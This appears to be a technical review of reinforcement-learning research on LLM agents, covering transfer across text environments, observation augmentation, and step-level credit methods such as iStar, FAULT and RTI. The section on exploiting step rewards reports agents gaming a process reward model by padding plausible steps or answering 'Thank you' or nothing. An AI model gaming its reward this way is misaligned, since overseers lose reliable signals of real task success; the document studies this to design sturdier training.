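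The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so a test there could not have shown any loss of performance. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one with GRPO for 20 steps in WebShop. They gave the other warm-up training to imitate expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and a smaller number of ordinary attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each model for 150 steps in a single environment.

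These are the success rates without warm-up, averaged over three runs:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Agents improved a great deal in the environment where they trained and mostly got worse elsewhere. Training in Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, and training in WebShop cut ALFWorld success by more than half. Sokoban success rose slightly after training elsewhere, but from a low base.

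The drop in WebShop success partly reflects forgetting, because the starting model had been trained in WebShop just before it was trained in Sokoban. Even after the drop, its success rate was well above the original model's.

### Warm-up training protects what it covers

The results were different for the model with warm-up training:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
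| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

With warm-up, WebShop success fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent after training in Sokoban. But success in Sokoban, the one environment missing from the warm-up data, fell by about a third after training in ALFWorld or WebShop, whereas without warm-up it had risen slightly.

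A version of the model itself generated the warm-up attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, and the researchers kept the failed ones. Seeing how an environment responds may therefore be enough to protect an agent's performance there. Warm-up is useful only if the designers know roughly which environments the agent will work in, since it seems to weaken skills it doesn't cover.

### Which training environments do the least harm

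Liu and colleagues ranked training environments by the success rates they produced in each test environment, then added up each one's ranks, so a lower total means better transfer. They then looked for properties associated with a low total. The two that stood out were the amount of information in an observation, measured by its length in characters, and the amount of planning a task needs, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps.

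| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban combine long observations with long attempts, while WebShop and ALFWorld each lack one of the two. Realism does not explain the ranking. ALFWorld looks much more like ScienceWorld than Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, does, yet agents trained in Sokoban scored 13.0 per cent in ScienceWorld, compared with 10.0 per cent for agents trained in ALFWorld.

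Many explanations could fit results from only four environments, however, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Ranking the environments can also exaggerate small differences between them. The planning measure depends heavily on how often the model fails, and it puts the four environments in exactly the same order as the starting model's failure rate does. Tasks that are hard for this model might therefore transfer better, whether or not they need long plans.

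Liu and colleagues also checked whether agents that learn more in training forget more elsewhere. They trained in Sokoban for twice as long, which raised success there to about 82 per cent, the same level the ALFWorld agent reached in its own environment. The Sokoban agent still did better than the ALFWorld agent in WebShop, by 36.9 to 30.5 per cent. But its success in ScienceWorld fell from 13.0 to 9.7 per cent, so it no longer had an advantage there.

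### Adding irrelevant text

The length of an observation is easy to change without changing the task. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, the text described extra objects, such as a rusty pan. In WebShop, it consisted of advertisements and unsuitable products. In Sokoban, it described unreachable objects beyond the walls. The rewards and rules stayed the same, so the agent had to pick out the information it needed. This is a text version of the image augmentation used to train robots.

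The table gives success rates without and with the added text. The last column is the change in the total across test environments:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, no warm-up | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – | +19.9% |
| WebShop, no warm-up | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – | +22.0% |
| Sokoban, no warm-up | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – | +29.6% |
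| ALFWorld, warm-up | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 | +7.0% |
| WebShop, warm-up | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 | +33.4% |
| Sokoban, warm-up | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 | +5.7% |

In the first row, the total rises from 15.2 + 14.0 = 29.2 to 23.8 + 11.2 = 35.0, a gain of 5.8/29.2, or 19.9 per cent. The paper reports larger gains for the three runs without warm-up (32.6, 35.5 and 42.5 per cent), but these do not follow from its formula and success rates.

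The total rose in all six runs, although success in Sokoban fell in the two runs without warm-up that tested it. In the training environment, the added text changed success by less than two points in four of the runs. In the other two, it raised success by four points for the WebShop agent without warm-up and lowered it by four points for the ALFWorld agent with warm-up.

Mostly, though, the added text only reduced the loss of performance caused by training. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the agent trained with added text still did worse than the starting model. The exception was the agent trained in WebShop after warm-up, whose success rate in ALFWorld rose from 21.9 to 25.8 per cent.

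Liu and colleagues conclude that richer observations cause better transfer. But the added text also changed at random, which may have improved transfer by keeping the agent from relying on exact wording. Adding the same irrelevant sentences to every observation would help separate the two explanations, because it would lengthen the text without varying it.

### Better training scores without better transfer

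In the experiments described so far, the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave only the action. These agents had lower success rates in the unfamiliar environments in 13 of 17 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. After warm-up and training in ALFWorld, an agent that wrote out its reasoning succeeded in 30.5 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent for an agent that gave only the action.

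Training scores did not reliably predict performance in other environments. Agents trained without written reasoning had lower success in the training environment in four of the seven runs and higher success in the other three. With warm-up, for example, the agent trained in Sokoban without written reasoning solved 74.8 per cent of Sokoban tasks, compared with 49.8 per cent for the agent that reasoned. Yet it did worse in all three other environments, including ALFWorld, where its success rate was 9.2 per cent compared with 20.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that agents without written reasoning learn shortcuts specific to one environment. Some of the difference may arise because these agents were also tested without reasoning, which might have lowered the model's performance even before training.

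Longer training can have a similar effect on new tasks of a familiar kind. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a newer but even smaller model, to fix software bugs. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems that it had not trained on. The share it solved rose from 44.2 per cent before training to 48.0 per cent after 40 updates with GRPO, then fell to 46.0 per cent after 90, even though its training reward kept rising. The two-point fall is only ten problems and could be chance, but the extra training brought no visible benefit on new problems.

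It is unclear how far the four-environment results apply to stronger models, which may start with more skills than a small model and keep more of them during training.

### Giving credit to individual steps

GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, so training can reinforce mistakes made in successful attempts. Light and colleagues had a stronger model label individual turns as correct or incorrect. After ten updates with GRPO, their agent had become more likely to produce 44 per cent of the correct turns and 45 per cent of the incorrect ones. They also trained the agent only to predict its own written explanations of past attempts. The prompt for these explanations asked it to focus on a consequential decision. With this training, the figures were 32 per cent for correct turns and 21 per cent for incorrect ones. This agent solved 49.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after 20 updates,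 slightly more than GRPO's best reported result.

A more direct approach is to give each step its own reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, developed a method called iStar, which learns these rewards by comparing better attempts with worse ones, somewhat as ConSpec does. A second language model, the reward model $\pi_\phi$, learns to make the actions in better attempts more probable. The reward for action $a_t$ after observations $o_{1:t}$ is

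$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's previous policy and β sets the scale. If β is 0.1 and the reward model makes an action 1.5 times as probable as the old policy does, the reward is 0.1 × log 1.5 ≈ 0.04. iStar turns these rewards into an advantage for each step and adds it to the advantage for the whole attempt.

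The reward model learns by predicting which of two attempts, $\tau^+$ or $\tau^-$, was better:

$$P(\tau^+\text{ better})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^+-\sum_t r_t^-\Big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so a difference of 1 between the totals gives a probability of 0.73. Each comparison depends only on the totals, so many ways of dividing the credit among steps fit it equally well. The model can locate a decisive step only by comparing many attempts that share some steps and differ in others. As with ConSpec, an unnecessary habit could also earn credit if every better attempt shared it.

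The baseline was RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. In WebShop, the agent succeeded in 21.5 per cent of tasks before training, 77.4 per cent after RLOO and 86.5 per cent with iStar added. In a version of Sokoban with images, the rates were 14.1, 86.3 and 91.7 per cent. The game's own rewards for individual steps helped much less than iStar's, in a single run of each method. These gains were measured in the environments where the agents trained, so they don't show better transfer.

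In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations, the gains were small. On the hard scenarios, a judge's score for how well the agent reached its goal rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 with iStar when the agent talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a scale of 0 to 10, though the paper describes them as 14 and 48 per cent.

### Pricing an agent's mistakes

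*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FAULT, a method that looks for mistakes instead of good steps. Before reinforcement learning, a stronger model reads some of the agent's attempts and lists the errors, quoting the step where each occurred. A check removes any error whose quotation does not match the step. The agent learns to write such lists and then diagnoses its own attempts during training.

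FAULT also estimates how costly each type of error is. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and gives a higher price to errors that are more frequent in the failures. Let $n_k$ be the number of errors of type *k* in an attempt of *T* steps, and $w_k$ their price, from 0 to 1. The penalty for the whole attempt, and the share assigned to step *t*, are

$$P=\lambda\min\Big(1,\sum_k w_k\frac{n_k}{T}\Big) \qquad\qquad \delta_t=P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_j h_j}$$

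Here $h_t$ is the total weight of the errors at step *t*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an attempt of ten steps contains two errors, with weights of 1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.4, the total penalty is 0.4 × (1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.06, of which 0.04 falls on the first error and 0.02 on the second. These penalties let the agent learn even when all its attempts at a task fail or all succeed, as happened in about 60 per cent of the groups in early ALFWorld runs.

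Zhu and colleagues tested FAULT on new tasks of the same kinds as in training. These are the results for a model with four billion parameters:

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 20.5 | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GRPO after learning to diagnose errors | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

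Learning to diagnose errors accounts for more than half of FAULT's advantage over plain GRPO in ALFWorld. The remaining 19.4 points are a better estimate of the penalties' effect than the full gap. On search questions, which allow at most four steps, FAULT did slightly worse than GRPO with the same preparation. Step-level credit may matter less when the outcome follows soon after every decision.

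Placing the penalty on particular steps seems to help. An earlier version that spread the penalty over the whole attempt reached 77.6 per cent in ALFWorld, though it differed in other ways too. FAULT still often misidentified the worst step. In 300 failed attempts, the step it penalised most heavily matched the one that an independent language model judged decisive only 82 times.

FAULT's penalties could also be wrong in other environments. In ALFWorld, it discourages the agent from returning to places it has already searched, because doing so wastes steps. In an environment where objects move, going back could be right. The tests don't measure this, since each agent was trained and tested on the same benchmark.

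### When agents exploit step rewards

An agent may also learn to collect step rewards without doing the task. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this with mathematics problems. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution, and trained it on human judgements of whether steps were correct.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards. A solution with three planning steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.2 totals 2.5, while a correct solution with two steps that score 0.8 each totals 1.6. An agent can therefore earn more by adding plausible steps than by getting the answer right. In one example, training made planning more likely and calculation less likely, which teaches the model to plan without solving anything. Agents trained on such totals collapsed after about 25 training steps. By step 80,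 their average score was around 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent before training.

Cheng and colleagues instead judged each solution by its worst step. If step *w* has the lowest reward of the *n* steps, the return from step *t* is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The wrong solution above now has a return of −0.2 at the start, and the correct one has 0.8. Training was more stable, but after about 270 steps the agent still began to exploit the reward model, answering problems with "Thank you" or with nothing. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without taking later steps into account.

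Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems largely prevented this. Average accuracy on five tests was 48.3 per cent with rewards for correct answers alone, 49.3 per cent with step rewards alone, and 53.3 per cent with both. About 90 per cent of the 5-point gain over correct-answer rewards alone came from one test, AMC23, but combining the rewards also gave the best average for two other models.

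This failure came from a wrong reward, unlike the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. iStar and FAULT both keep the reward for the final outcome, which should limit the problem. FAULT also caps its penalties so that steps in a successful attempt still score higher than steps in a failed one.

### Correcting the decisive mistake

Rollout-Time Intervention (RTI) adds no reward for individual steps. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, noticed that agents often fail because of one early mistake, even when they have the knowledge and tools to finish the task. In a simulated telephone helpline, for example, an agent tried to run a network check that only the customer could run. RTI corrects such mistakes during training:

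1. The agent attempts a task eight times. If any attempt succeeds, training proceeds as in GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the agent tries again while another copy of the model compares each step with the answer or scoring rules, which are hidden from the agent. This copy flags errors that are likely to ruin the attempt.
3. A further copy rewrites the flagged step with as few changes as possible. In the helpline example, the agent would now ask the customer to run the check.
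4. Two filters discard unsuitable corrections. One rejects those that reveal hidden information, and the other rejects those the agent would have been unlikely to write itself.
5. If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures, and the agent trains on the group.

The second filter uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

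Here $p_i$ is the probability the agent gave to the *i*th of the *n* words or word fragments in the correction. RTI accepts a perplexity of up to 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 0.2.

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues chose 20 hard tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office work, research and similar jobs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 160 new variants of those tasks, then tested it on the original 20 and on 179 other tasks whose families had contributed nothing to the training data:

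| Agent | 20 tasks from trained families | 179 tasks from unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.25% | 54.34% |
| GRPO | 52.50% | 56.56% |
| RTI | 85.00% | 62.92% |

RTI's pass rate on the unseen families rose by 8.58 points, while GRPO's rose by 2.22. This is better evidence of transfer than iStar or FAULT provides, because the new tasks were not variants of the training tasks. But RTI's lead over GRPO was only about a fifth as large on the unseen families as on the trained ones. All the tasks also came from the same benchmark, so the change was smaller than moving from Sokoban to WebShop.

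Chen and colleagues argue that some of the unseen tasks cannot be solved in the test environment, and that RTI has essentially reached the highest possible score on the rest. Their own results suggest that it could score higher. When they counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, the success rate averaged 70.73 per cent over one to four attempts, so the agent could solve some of the tasks it failed on a single attempt.

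It is also unclear how much RTI depends on finding decisive steps. In the helpline tasks, the checking model flagged 57 per cent of the steps it examined, too many to be a small set of critical moments. RTI also gives more weight to the words that change the agent's plan, but removing this weighting lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points on the helpline and 2.0 points in a navigation task. Removing the filter that prevents leaks had a much larger effect in navigation, where success fell from 57.33 to 26.00 per cent, below GRPO's 35.33.

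Another method, LUFFY, replaces failed attempts with successful ones from a much larger model. It passed 61.25 per cent of the 20 hard tasks, compared with RTI's 85.00, which suggests that an agent learns more from corrected versions of its own attempts than from a stronger model's attempts. But the comparison on unseen families did not include LUFFY, so RTI's better transfer could come from correcting the decisive step or simply from having successes to learn from on tasks where GRPO had none.
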